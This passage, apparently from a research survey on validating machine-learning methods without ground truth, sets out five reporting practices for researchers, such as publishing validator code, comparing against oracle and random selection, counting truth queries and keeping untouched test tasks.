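Reward-learning researchers can easily run a small version of this test by adding a policy they know is bad, such as one that keeps a robot still or always agrees with the user, and checking whether the validator rejects it.

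### What to report

Oliver and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both end with advice on reporting. Together with the other audits and experiments, their advice suggests five practices for anyone proposing a method that is meant to work without the truth:

1. Name the validator for each choice, including the hyperparameters, the checkpoint and the version of the method that the paper features. Different choices often rely on different information.
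2. Publish the code that applies the validator. The domain-adaptation audit found papers that named a label-free validator while their code used target labels. Publishing every candidate's scores as well would let other researchers try a different validator without retraining anything.
3. Show the scores with and without oracle selection side by side, using the same pool of candidates, and add the score of a random pick. A reader could then see how much of the possible gain the validator captured.
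4. Count the queries to the truth, including those made during development. The more queries researchers make, the more the best score can owe to luck and to information that users lack, as with the agents that had unlimited access to a scorer. The count also sets the fair baseline, which is a model trained on the same number of true labels.
5. Keep at least one task untouched until the method, its settings and its selection rule are final, then run it once and report the result whatever it is. Several such tasks are better, since results vary so much between tasks. If the researchers revise the method after seeing the score, they need a new task.
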